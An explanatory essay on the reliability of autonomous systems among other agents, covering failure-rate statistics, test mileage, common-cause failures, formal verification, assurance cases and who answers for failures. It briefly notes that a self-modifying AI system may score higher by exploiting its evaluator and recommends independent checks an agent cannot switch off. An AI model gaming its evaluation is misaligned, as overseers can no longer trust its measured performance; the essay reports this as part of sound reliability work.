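# Reliability of autonomous systems among other agents, and why it calls for reasoning about responsibility

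## What reliability and responsibility mean for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include a driverless car and a program that uses a language model to search files, call other software and send messages for its user. The reliability of such a system is the probability that it does its intended job for a stated period under stated conditions. Most autonomous systems work among other agents, which are people, robots or programs that choose actions. A system that contains several agents is called a multi-agent system. For example, a delivery robot shares the street with pedestrians, cyclists and the robots of rival firms.

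Some computer scientists argue that engineering assurance alone cannot keep an autonomous system reliable among other agents. They say that designers, and the systems themselves, also need methods for working out who can do a task, who must do it and who answers for its failure. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022) make this case in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, a position paper that proposes a research programme and reports no experiments. Whether they are right depends first on what "reliable" and "responsible" mean, since engineers and philosophers use each word in more than one way.

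### Reliability as a probability

Reliability theory starts from the time T at which a machine first fails. The reliability function R(t) is the probability that T comes later than t. Its companion is the failure rate: take the machines that still work at a given age, ask what fraction of them will fail in the next short interval, and divide by the length of the interval. Where that rate has the same value λ at every age, the surviving fraction shrinks in the same proportion hour after hour, and

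R(t) = exp(−λt).

*ETL 1110-2-560*, a US Army Corps of Engineers technical letter on mature equipment, gives this exponential form as the most common one in reliability analysis. Under this form, the mean time to failure is 1/λ. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its handbook that no other distribution has a constant failure rate.

A pump with λ = 0.001 failures per hour has a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours. Its chance of running for 100 hours is exp(−0.1), or about 90%, and its chance of running for the full 1,000 hours is exp(−1), or about 37%. A buyer who expects every such pump to last 1,000 hours will therefore be wrong about nearly two in three. The formula also leaves out ageing, so it gives a pump that has run for 900 hours the same chance of surviving the next 100 as a new one. For this reason, NIST ties the model to the flat part of the "bathtub" curve, a plot of failure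 rate against age that starts high because of early defects, levels out for most of a system's life and climbs again as parts wear.

Estimating λ requires counting failures, so its value depends on what counts as a failure and on the conditions under which the machine works. The formula has no separate term for either. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore accept a reliability claim only when it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold. For an AI system, it covers the intended users, the kinds of input, the assumptions about the software tools the system calls, the expected drift in its surroundings and any hostile conditions. The "t" in R(t) also has to be defined, because exposure may be measured in miles, hours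 of work or calls to a tool.

A reliability figure of 99% is almost worthless unless the reader knows how failure was defined. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning, and they count it as a success when a system notices a gap in its own reasoning and hands the case to a human. A customer who only wants right answers quickly would score both cases the other way, and either scoring is defensible.

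Engineers combine these pieces in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe or reliable in its operating envelope. Pan and colleagues describe a near equivalent, the "reliability case", a written argument that includes the envelope, the measurements, the test results and a list of changes that require engineers to update it. Its evidence goes out of date when the model, its data or its tools change.

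### Reliability judged in society

According to Yazdanpanah and colleagues, engineering textbooks treat reliability as agreement between a system's behaviour and its design goals. They instead judge reliability in relation to the society in which the system acts, and call it a sociotechnical notion because it involves people and rules as well as the machine. They offer no replacement for R(t) and no way to measure reliability in their sense, but they describe cases in which the two views lead to different judgments. For example, an autonomous vehicle may meet its design goals by perfectly following its owner's instruction to keep its plans private, yet make the street more dangerous because other road users lack the information they need to avoid hitting it.

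Judging from engineering practice, the contrast between reliability and responsibility is probably less deep than it looks. An engineer can count endangering other road users as a failure, and R(t) then works as before.

Pan and colleagues already count privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and policy violations as failures, and one of their four levels of failure covers networks and governance. Two differences remain. The first is who gets to define failure, the manufacturer or the people who live with the machine. The second is whether anyone can specify the operating envelope in advance when it includes people who learn and change their habits.

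The sociotechnical reading also risks making it true by definition that reliability calls for reasoning about responsibility. If "reliable" already means that somebody answers for the system's failures, no experiment could count against the claim. The claim has empirical content only if reliability remains the probability of doing a job, however much society's demands shape the description of that job.

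### Three robots in a hospital

In a hypothetical example of how other agents affect reliability, robots A, B and C carry medicines through hospital corridors that staff also use. Each robot belongs to a different firm. A round succeeds if at least two robots arrive.

The classical method works well when robot A is alone in a corridor. Engineers list the floors, doors and lifts, run A for a few thousand trips and estimate its failure rate. Suppose staff then start using the corridor, and nurses discover that A stops for anyone who steps in front of it. Within a month they cut across its path without looking, and A starts to miss its rounds, although nobody has changed its software. Its failure rate now depends on habits that its own behaviour produced, so the figure from the first month no longer applies in the second. On this point, Yazdanpanah and colleagues draw on co-active design, which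 treats the activities of people and machines in a team as interdependent. Its designers want teammates to be able to observe, predict and direct one another, and to take over one another's tasks.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues expect that different teams will design and own the agents in one system, for different objectives, and that this will make resilient design harder. In the hospital, one firm may set its robot to save battery and another may set its robot to arrive first, and the two may then block each other at the lift even though both follow their specifications exactly. An update at one firm changes the operating envelope of the other two robots, whose owners may never hear of it. Pan and colleagues give an example from maintenance work in which a program retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action.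 No single component appears to have failed in isolation. Separate ownership also doesn't guarantee that the three robots are independent. Three firms can easily buy the same navigation software, and Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents that run on the same model tended to fail together.

Agents may also share control, either by steering at the same time or by taking turns. In flexible autonomy, a machine sometimes acts entirely by itself and sometimes under close human guidance. Yazdanpanah and colleagues give the example of surgery, where robots might perform some steps alone and surgeons others, and ask who would be responsible, and to what extent, if the operation failed. If a nurse can take over robot C by remote control, C's reliability depends partly on the nurse's attention and speed. Designers can easily demand too much of both. In *Unravelling Responsibility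 for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) call it unfeasible to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds.

### The senses of "responsible"

The question "What is a person responsible for?" can be about fault or credit after the event, or about duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated the senses of "responsible" in a 1967 essay, reprinted a year later in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. He opened with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he held the winter storms responsible. Doctors found him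 responsible for his actions, meaning sane. The courts held him responsible, meaning that he had to face punishment and pay for the damage.

The captain's job is a case of role-responsibility, the duties that come with a place in an organisation or with an agreed task. Hart gives the example of two friends on a mountaineering trip, one of whom looks after the food and the other the maps. Porter and colleagues add that, for a role to be assigned fairly, the duty should be clear, suit the context, be feasible and not conflict with the holder's other duties.

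Role-responsibility falls under the wider notion of forward-looking responsibility, which is the responsibility to see that a task gets done or a harm is avoided. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) adopt the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of "seeing to it". The responsible person makes sure that a process is in place to bring about the result, checks from time to time that it still works, and changes it when it no longer looks likely to succeed. The director of a bus company, for example, meets this responsibility by hiring qualified drivers and having the buses inspected. She has still met it if a storm then wrecks a bus and harms the passengers, whereas a director who checked nothing has failed to meet it even if the passengers arrive safely by luck.

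A record of good outcomes is weak evidence that somebody is making sure they happen. Van de Poel and Sand require only that the responsible person can secure the result under normal circumstances. This condition limits what responsibility requires, roughly as the operating envelope limits what reliability requires, and both are open to dispute over what counts as normal.

An agent has backward-looking responsibility for an outcome that has occurred and is attributed to that agent. Van de Poel and Sand explain that this differs from forward-looking responsibility in viewpoint, not verb tense. Asking today who would be to blame if a bus crashed next year is backward-looking, because the person asking imagines that the crash has already happened. If someone asks whose job it was last year to prevent a crash, the question is forward-looking, because it concerns what was still ahead at that time.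 Backward-looking responsibility also has more than one kind.

Cause is the least demanding sense of responsibility. The storm in Hart's story could be a cause of the shipwreck without being to blame for it. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. This definition handles cases where the simpler test, whether the outcome would have happened anyway, gives an odd answer. In an example van de Poel and Sand discuss, three people, unaware of each other, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. The lake would still have been poisoned if any one of them had not poured, so by the simpler test none of them caused it. A medicine round in which all three robots fail to arrive has the same structure, and formal models that give each contributor a degree of responsibility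 have to handle such cases.

Accountability begins with a demand for an explanation. If someone slaps a friend mid-conversation, the friend may fairly ask why, even if the answer is a seizure and blame would be out of place. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, holds that responsibility is rooted in this ability to answer for oneself, by a justification or an excuse, and thinks that Hart gave too much weight to consequences such as punishment. Porter and colleagues, however, reserve "moral accountability" for being open to blame and sanction, while Yazdanpanah and colleagues connect accountability with failure to deliver an allocated task. A definition that suits assigned work combines these elements. Accountability is the duty to explain how one carried out an assigned task and to bear the consequences.

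An agent is usually considered blameworthy for an outcome only if it caused the outcome, had control over what happened, and knew or could have foreseen what would follow. A child who kills her father while playing with a pistol has caused his death, but she may not be blameworthy, since she may not have known what a pistol does.

Liability is the obligation to put things right, by compensation or repair, or to undergo a legal sanction. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer has to pay for damage an employee caused. Porter and colleagues warn against inferring one sense of responsibility from another. Holding a role, or being the most immediate cause of an accident, is not enough to make a person blameworthy or liable, and treating it as enough makes a scapegoat of whoever was closest to the machine.

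### Which senses fit a machine

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have legal or moral duties or be liable or blameworthy, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Pan and colleagues likewise advise against treating an AI agent as a moral subject. Yazdanpanah and colleagues are less clear on this point. An earlier article, *Different forms of responsibility in multiagent systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021), describes agents or groups of agents as responsible, blameworthy, accountable or sanctionable. In the position paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues deny that they want to make artefacts liable, but also write that any agent with a degree of autonomy may reasonably take a degree of liability. Their proposal does not depend on the latter claim, because a robot can lower the score of a risky action in its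 planning to account for a penalty that its owner would pay if harm occurred.

In the hospital, robot A can have the task of bringing its load and can be a cause of a failed round. The firm that owns A can have the duty to make sure A works, and can be accountable, blameworthy or liable when it does not. This still leaves open who must make sure that two of the three robots arrive, since each firm's duty may end with its own robot. The hospital could give that duty to its pharmacy manager, but on van de Poel and Sand's conditions she would need to know of a process that gets the medicines delivered, and be able to monitor it and step in. If she can neither see where the robots are nor reroute them, she does not meet those conditions, even if the duty is in her job description.

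## What testing, verification and safety arguments can establish

A firm with a duty to make sure its robot works needs evidence that it does. Its engineers can run the robot and count failures, prove that its design has certain properties, or combine tests and proofs in an assurance case. They can partly calculate how much these methods establish.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate λ and runs for an exposure t. Under the exponential model, its chance of getting through without a failure is exp(−λt). Once that chance falls to 5%, a clean record would be surprising for a machine that fails at rate λ. Solving exp(−λt) = 0.05 gives

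t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Testers need about 3/λ of exposure without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below λ. A hospital that wants to show that its robot fails on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trips in a row without a failure. The 95% confidence means that a robot that fails on exactly 1 trip in 1,000 would pass this test about one time in 20. It is not the probability that the hospital's robot is good enough, which also depends on what engineers knew about the robot beforehand.

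In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

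The test requires the fewest miles if nobody dies. If one person dies, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock expect driverless cars to have some fatal crashes, so they also calculate how far a fleet must drive to measure its fatality rate to within 20%. If that rate is the same as for human drivers, the fleet must drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers must drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the hundred cars 500 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same method, 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher.

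A commentator at Driverless Future objects that the report should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The commentator is right about the statistics, because the formula treats failures as separate events. Based on the commentator's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, counting crashes lowers the human failure rate by about 8% and raises the required test distance by about 9%.

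Failures can also cluster for other reasons, such as a software fault that recurs until someone fixes it. In Californian records of test cars leaving autonomous mode, Pan and colleagues found more variation than the simple model predicts. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly over two years, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the fall from chance.

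Safety-critical software can face far stricter targets. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) cites requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/λ rule, a failure-free test would have to run for 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years on a single computer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. It finds that reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures that occur as programmers remove faults and then extend it into the future, also need far too much testing.

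Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, judged that requirements for ultrahigh dependability often lie near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A program may well meet such requirements without anyone being able to show it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the most demanding safety level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

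Engineers rarely begin road testing knowing nothing about a vehicle's safety, though. In a mailing-list discussion headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock argues that the realistic question is how much road testing adds to engineers' existing confidence, since nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions.

Under Bayes' rule, the amount of test driving needed to show that a car is safe depends on how confident engineers were beforehand. Suppose they think that a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or exactly as dangerous. If they start out thinking these equally likely, they need about 300 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the car is the safer kind. If they start out 90% sure, they need only about 76 million, so prior evidence has replaced three-quarters of the driving. A single death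 in those 76 million miles, however, would leave them only about two-thirds sure. Somebody also has to justify the initial 90%, and a firm that wants to launch early has a reason to set it high.

Testers can also concentrate on conditions where failures are likely. Hardware engineers do this in accelerated tests, for example by heating or shaking a part. Pan and colleagues extend the method to AI systems, where testers can run more task cycles, inject errors or hostile inputs, or make operating conditions harder with bad weather or broken software tools. If dangerous conditions make up 1 mile in 1,000 and every fatal failure happens in them, testing only in those conditions cuts the 275 million miles to 275,000.

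The saving depends entirely on dangerous conditions making up only 1 mile in 1,000. If they make up 1 mile in 100, the true fatality rate could be ten times what the firm claims, and track tests would not reveal the error. The share of dangerous miles also depends on other road users. Kalra and Paddock recommend accelerated tests and simulation, but they expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

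### Why evidence expires

These calculations assume that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. The researcher in the mailing-list discussion agrees with another contributor, Phil Koopman, that such assumptions are normally wrong, but still finds the calculations useful. If a firm's mileage could not support its claim even under those assumptions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

A software update is the clearest break in a driving record because, strictly speaking, the new version has not driven any miles. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars cover about 1.8 million miles a month, so if the firm updates them monthly, a month without a fatality shows only that the version's fatality rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. To count the older miles as well, the firm has to argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. That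 argument may be good if programmers changed one isolated function, but it is much weaker if they retrained a neural network, because retraining can change how the car responds in situations that nobody meant to affect.

Pan and colleagues want engineers to treat retraining, a revised policy or a tighter permission as a repair, compare the failure record before and after it, and retest whatever parts it affects. For systems that modify themselves, they recommend that each retained change get a version number and an independent test, and that a human confirm consequential changes. One reason is that a self-modified system may score higher because it has learned to exploit the evaluator, or may have lost an ability.

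Earlier verification can also become invalid when a system moves to a new environment where the original assumptions don't hold, as Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop for specialists in verification and robotics. The change may be as small as people carrying umbrellas, if the training images contained few of them. It may also be a type of street furniture that did not exist when engineers collected the data.

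Adaptation by other agents is harder to notice because it comes without a version number or a change of site. Suppose hospital robot A fails in 1 trip in 1,000 before the nurses change their habits, and in 20 trips in 1,000 afterwards. If it makes 10,000 trips before the change and 500 after it, its log should show about 20 failures in 10,500 trips. That average, roughly 2 in 1,000, is about a tenth of the current rate.

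Checking only the recent trips would reveal the problem, since ten failures in 500 trips is far more than the 0.5 expected at the old rate. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend sequential monitoring, in which engineers test for a change in the failure rate as the data arrive. But this can detect a change only after some failures have happened, and it doesn't show whether the hospital should change the robot or the nurses' habits.

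### What a spare robot buys

A medicine round in the hospital needs two robots, so sending three provides one spare. Let each robot fail to arrive in 1 round of 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or three robots fail in the same round is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.3 rounds in 1,000. With two robots and no spare, about 20 rounds in 1,000 would fail.

Now suppose that a tenth of each robot's failures have a cause that stops all of them at once, such as a fault in navigation software that all three firms use. This is a common-cause failure. Each robot still fails in 1 round of 100, but the shared fault now strikes in 1 round of 1,000, and each robot fails for its own reasons in about 9 rounds of 1,000. The chance of a failed round becomes

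0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012.

About 1.2 rounds in 1,000 now fail, four times as many as before.

| Robots sent (two must arrive) | Failed rounds per 1,000, all failures independent | Failed rounds per 1,000, a tenth of failures common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.9 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 1.0 |

The third robot is worth having either way. The fourth adds almost no protection against a shared fault, because such a fault makes the round fail however many robots the hospital sends. Buying a robot with different navigation software would probably do more good.

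The hospital cannot detect the shared fault from the robots' separate records, because each robot fails in 1 round of 100 whether or not they share the fault. From those individual rates alone, the hospital can be sure only that at most 15 rounds in 1,000 will fail. To show that fewer will fail, it has to record joint failures. By the 3/λ rule, it needs about 3,000 rounds without a joint failure to show that they happen in fewer than 1 round in 1,000. At three rounds a day, this takes nearly three years, and the firms are unlikely to leave their software unchanged for that long.

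Buying software from three firms with separate programmers should help, but it is unclear how much. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain over a single version, but no agreement on the size of the gain. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently when reliability targets are extreme, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

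Suppose two programs each fail in 1 hour in 100,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together in 1 hour in 10 billion. If just 1% of one program's failures coincide with failures of the other, they fail together in 1 hour in 10 million, a thousand times as often. Showing that they fail together less than once in a billion hours would take the same 3 billion hours of testing that the second program was supposed to make unnecessary.

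Pan and colleagues give the same warning for AI systems and advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently. They summarise a study in which other researchers injected errors into the modules a simulated car uses to detect objects and locate itself. The model that best fitted the results gave each module its own failure rate, which rose after errors in the other modules. Models that treated the modules as independent fitted less well. Because the errors were artificial, the study shows that failures can spread between modules but not how often this happens on real roads.

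A group of agents can be less reliable than its best member. *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, 2023), a theoretical paper, describes four cars that share what they detect at a crossing. In a majority vote, a distant car with a poor view of a pedestrian counts as much as the nearest one. If the nearest car is right 99% of the time and two others are each independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote of these three is right only about 91% of the time. The cars could instead follow whichever has the best view, but then they would have no protection when that car is wrong. Saidi leaves the choice of rule open and notes that the ranking of the cars changes as they move.

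### Proofs about a model

NASA researchers argued that developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use formal methods, because testing cannot measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Formal verification, one such method, is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, such as never closing a lift door on a person. The proof is about a model, which is a precise description of the system and its surroundings.

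In model checking, a program examines every state that the model can reach. A simple model of the hospital lift might give each robot four possible states: approaching, waiting, riding or gone. Two robots have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states. If each robot must wait whenever the other is waiting, the checker will find the state in which both wait forever. The engineers can add a rule that the lower-numbered robot goes first, then run the checker again and learn that no reachable state blocks both robots. In theorem proving, engineers derive a property of the model from axioms, which also works for models with infinitely many states.

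A successful check covers every case in the model, including rare ones that might not occur in millions of trips. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of robots. If each robot has four states, three robots have 64 joint states and ten have more than a million, before the model includes positions, speeds or people. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, therefore tell designers to plan for verification from the start. They add that reliability analysis stays tractable only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. The designer of a single robot cannot ensure this on a street or in a hospital, because other people decide how many agents will be there.

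The model may also be wrong. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for removing space debris, which must choose a point on a piece of debris, grasp it and pull the debris closer. Its engineers wrote down 20 requirements, proved some properties of the software and added monitors that checked others as the robot ran. The monitors caught faults the engineers had injected, but the physical robot revealed gaps in some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. Farrell and colleagues call this difference between models and real systems the "reality gap" and consider it a major obstacle.

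Perception widens the gap because engineers can prove some properties of a neural network, but only those they can state precisely, and nobody has a precise definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a car that detects a person in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus and infers that someone is crossing the road. A proof that the car always stops for detected pedestrians would remain valid, but the car would brake unnecessarily.

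Runtime verification avoids part of this difficulty by checking the actual system while it works. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor tracked the distance between a human worker and a robot hanging from an overhead frame. A monitor does not need a complete model of the worker, but it does need working sensors and a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is not always safe, for example when a delivery robot is in front of a fire door.

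### Contracts between components

Engineers can make large systems easier to verify by giving each component an assume-guarantee contract of the form "if assumption A holds, the component guarantees G". Farrell and colleagues illustrate this with a four-component exploration rover. Each component has a contract in formal logic, and engineers can verify the component with whichever method suits it best. They then check that the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of the others.

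In the hospital, robot A might guarantee delivery within ten minutes on the assumption that every other robot leaves the lift within 30 seconds. A's firm does not need to see the software of robots B and C if their firms guarantee the 30-second limit, which is useful when the firms are rivals. After an update to robot B, engineers would have to verify only B again, because the other contracts still hold as long as B meets its guarantee.

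Contracts between robots can fail if they are circular. Suppose robot A guarantees to give way if robot B does, and B guarantees to give way if A does. Both can then refuse without breaking their contracts. The usual remedy is to require each robot to give way at the next step if the others have kept their contracts at every step so far. No robot has broken a contract before the first step, so all of them must give way then, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

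The harder problem is that many agents have no contract. A nurse has not promised to stay out of the robot's way, and a child on a pavement cannot. The firm has to make assumptions about how they will behave, and the guarantee lapses whenever an assumption fails. If robot A's contract has five assumptions and each fails in 1 trip of 100, the guarantee may lapse in up to 5 trips of 100, and the proof places no limit on what the robot does in those trips.

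Farrell and colleagues suggest contracts with probabilistic guarantees, which would suit perception components that are right most of the time. They estimate that practical languages for component contracts are 10 to 20 years away. When one software agent passes a task to another in ordinary language, it may also lose some of the task's conditions. Pan and colleagues therefore advise checking each consequential action against the original authorisation rather than a summary that has passed through several agents. An independent program that the agent cannot switch off should do the checking.

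### Assurance cases and safety standards

An assurance case combines tests, proofs and contracts, each of which supports part of a claim. Older safety standards mostly prescribed practices for developers to follow. The avionics standard DO-178B, for instance, required an expensive form of test coverage, although studies had not confirmed its benefits. Under the newer, goal-based approach, developers choose their own methods but must give direct evidence that the particular system meets its goals.

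UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, takes the goal-based approach. It requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and lists many topics the case must cover, including interaction with people and changes after release. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular technology. Two firms can both follow UL 4600 and still differ greatly in how safe their products are, because the result depends on the claims they choose and how critically an assessor reads the argument.

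ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to make the known hazardous ones safe and find the unknown hazardous ones.

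Testers cannot list the unknown scenarios, but they can roughly estimate how often new ones still appear. If a log of 10,000 trips contains 20 kinds of hazard that occurred exactly once, a standard statistical estimate puts the chance of meeting a new kind on the next trip at about 20 in 10,000. This assumes that the next trip is like the earlier ones. If cyclists learn how to make a driverless car give way, they can create a kind of hazard that testers would have no reason to expect from the log.

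An assurance case is only as strong as the claims it rests on. Suppose the hospital's case claims that fewer than 1 round in 1,000 fails. With three robots that each fail in 1 round in 100, this is true only if at most about 7% of each robot's failures are common to all three. The case therefore needs evidence that the shared proportion is that low, which evidence about how well each robot avoids obstacles would not provide. Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to combine evidence from different methods, or even how to be sure that two methods verified the same property. They also find existing standards poorly suited to systems that learn and adapt in open environments.

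There is even less evidence about the reliability of software agents. Pan and colleagues use the Californian road-test data to show how to fill in a reliability case, but they know of no comparable field records for agents that use software tools. Incident reports describe what went wrong but not how many tasks the agents carried out, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Most of the controlled studies that Pan and colleagues cite are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the researchers introduced. Pan and colleagues recommend strict permissions, verified information and controlled memory as sound practice, but concede that nobody has measured how much these controls improve reliability in use.

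They also advise engineers to write the reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. In the hospital, each firm can do this for its own robot. But the claim about the whole round needs a record of joint failures, which none of the three firms can compile from its own logs.

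## The argument that engineering assurance is not enough

Reliability engineers can explain why the hospital needs a record of joint failures, but they cannot calculate who should keep it. In *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) treat such questions as part of reliability. They published the paper in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a conference on multi-agent systems and expanded it into the position paper of 2022. Neither paper reports experiments, so their case rests entirely on reasoning.

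### Four premises and a conclusion

The papers do not number their premises, but the argument about reliability comes down to four:

1. Some components of an autonomous system will fail, however carefully engineers design it.
2. Whether an agent can do a task depends on the circumstances and on the other agents present.
3. People and machines share control of many systems, and control passes back and forth between them.
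4. Different teams design and own the agents, for different purposes, so no single designer owns the whole.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues conclude that a reliable system needs a method for deciding who can do a task, who must do it and who answers for it.

Few engineers would deny that components fail, but on its own this premise only calls for spares. The premise about ability adds to it, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate this with a picnic for which Alice is responsible for transport and Bob for food. If Alice is a driverless car, somebody has to check that she can make the trip in that day's road and traffic conditions. In the hospital, robot A can reach the third floor only when the lift works and robot B is not blocking it. A list of duties written at installation will therefore sometimes give A a task that it cannot do.

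The premise about control is a reply to philosophers who say that humans should always stay in control and so remain responsible. Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that people cannot always know which part of a system they are expected to take over, or when. They also think control should sometimes pass from the human to the system. For example, it may be safer to let an autopilot lead when it can observe more than the pilot.

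The argument is much weaker for closed fleets than for open settings such as streets, where separate ownership is common. A firm that owns every robot in a warehouse can write their duties into the software and change them quickly. The papers do not state this limit explicitly.

The premises also support only part of the conclusion. They give reasons to ask who can do a task and who must, but they do not show that a system works more often because somebody answers for its failures afterwards. Responsibility might help through repair, since somebody has to find and remove the cause of a failure. It might also help through incentives, and *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) offers an argument about these from English law. If a hospital porter negligently injures a patient, the hospital usually has to pay compensation, even if it did nothing wrong itself. A robot is not a legal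 person and cannot be negligent, so a patient injured by one has to prove that the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault, or that the manufacturer sold a defective product. The hospital can therefore reduce its legal exposure by replacing the porter with a robot, even a more dangerous one.

Burton and colleagues propose a statute that would make users liable for an autonomous system roughly as employers are for their staff. They cite legal scholarship for the view that liability deters organisations from harmful conduct, but they do not measure its effect on the makers or users of autonomous systems.

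### Two proposals for reliability

Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose using degrees of responsibility to measure resilience, meaning a system's ability to keep working after a failure. They imagine three software agents, of which only agent A is responsible for updating a stored value. If A fails, no other agent can correct the problem. If at least two coordinated agents share the responsibility, one can still make the update when another fails. Under this proposal, a system becomes more resilient but somewhat less efficient when no agent has full responsibility for its task.

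A designer could use these degrees of responsibility to look for single points of failure. If only robot A has the code for the pharmacy door, A has full responsibility for collecting the medicines, and the round fails whenever A does. Yazdanpanah and colleagues leave open which formal definition of "degree" to use, and whether the degree tracks resilience depends on that definition.

They also propose allocating each task to an agent that is both able to do it and accountable for doing it. An agent may meet only one of these conditions. Robot C may be able to carry a night delivery that its firm never agreed to make, and a pharmacy manager may be accountable for a round that she cannot reroute. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want users to be assured that, at every point of operation, it is possible to determine who accounts for a failure. They suggest using co-active design and formal models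 of organisations, which describe roles, delegation and shared control.

Similar ideas now appear in work on software agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions that allocate a task, after matching it to an agent's capabilities if necessary, and transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a user, Alice, who gives her trading agent a digital credential to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent has the authority to act, but Alice, as its owner, remains accountable. "Able and accountable" may therefore describe a machine that does the task together with a person who answers for it, which is easier to defend than calling the machine itself accountable.

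### What people intend and what they specify

Engineers test and verify a system largely against its specification. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They give three causes: the system's surroundings are complex and keep changing, the system itself is complex and unpredictable, and people hand it decisions that used to depend on human judgment.

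A human driver may cross a solid centre line to get round an obstacle, although this breaks a traffic law. An autonomous car may hold up traffic if it never crosses the line, but if it is allowed to cross, it needs a rule for when to do so. Instead of writing that rule, programmers can let the car learn from examples, but then they have to show that it learned what they intended. Burton and colleagues describe how an image classifier might give an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person would see no difference between the frames.

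Their other case is AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in intensive care. It uses 48 variables to assign a patient to one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It ignores the patient's history and works only from the electronic record. It may therefore recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can tell that the patient already has too much.

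Such advice could follow correctly from the system's design and still harm the patient, so safety depends on the doctor, who makes the final decision. If she forms her own opinion every time, she gets less use out of the system, but if she accepts its advice blindly, the system is in effect making the decision. Testing the software alone will not show which of these happens on a busy ward.

Manufacturers can narrow the semantic gap by restricting what a system does, for example by keeping a driverless car within a well-mapped district, though this makes the system less useful. Burton and colleagues also want teams of engineers, ethicists and lawyers to work through borderline cases during design, and the safety case to set out which responsibilities belong to the manufacturer, the operator and the user. These measures all extend engineering assurance. Their paper gives good support for the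 view that assurance has left something out, but no reason to think that engineers cannot add it.

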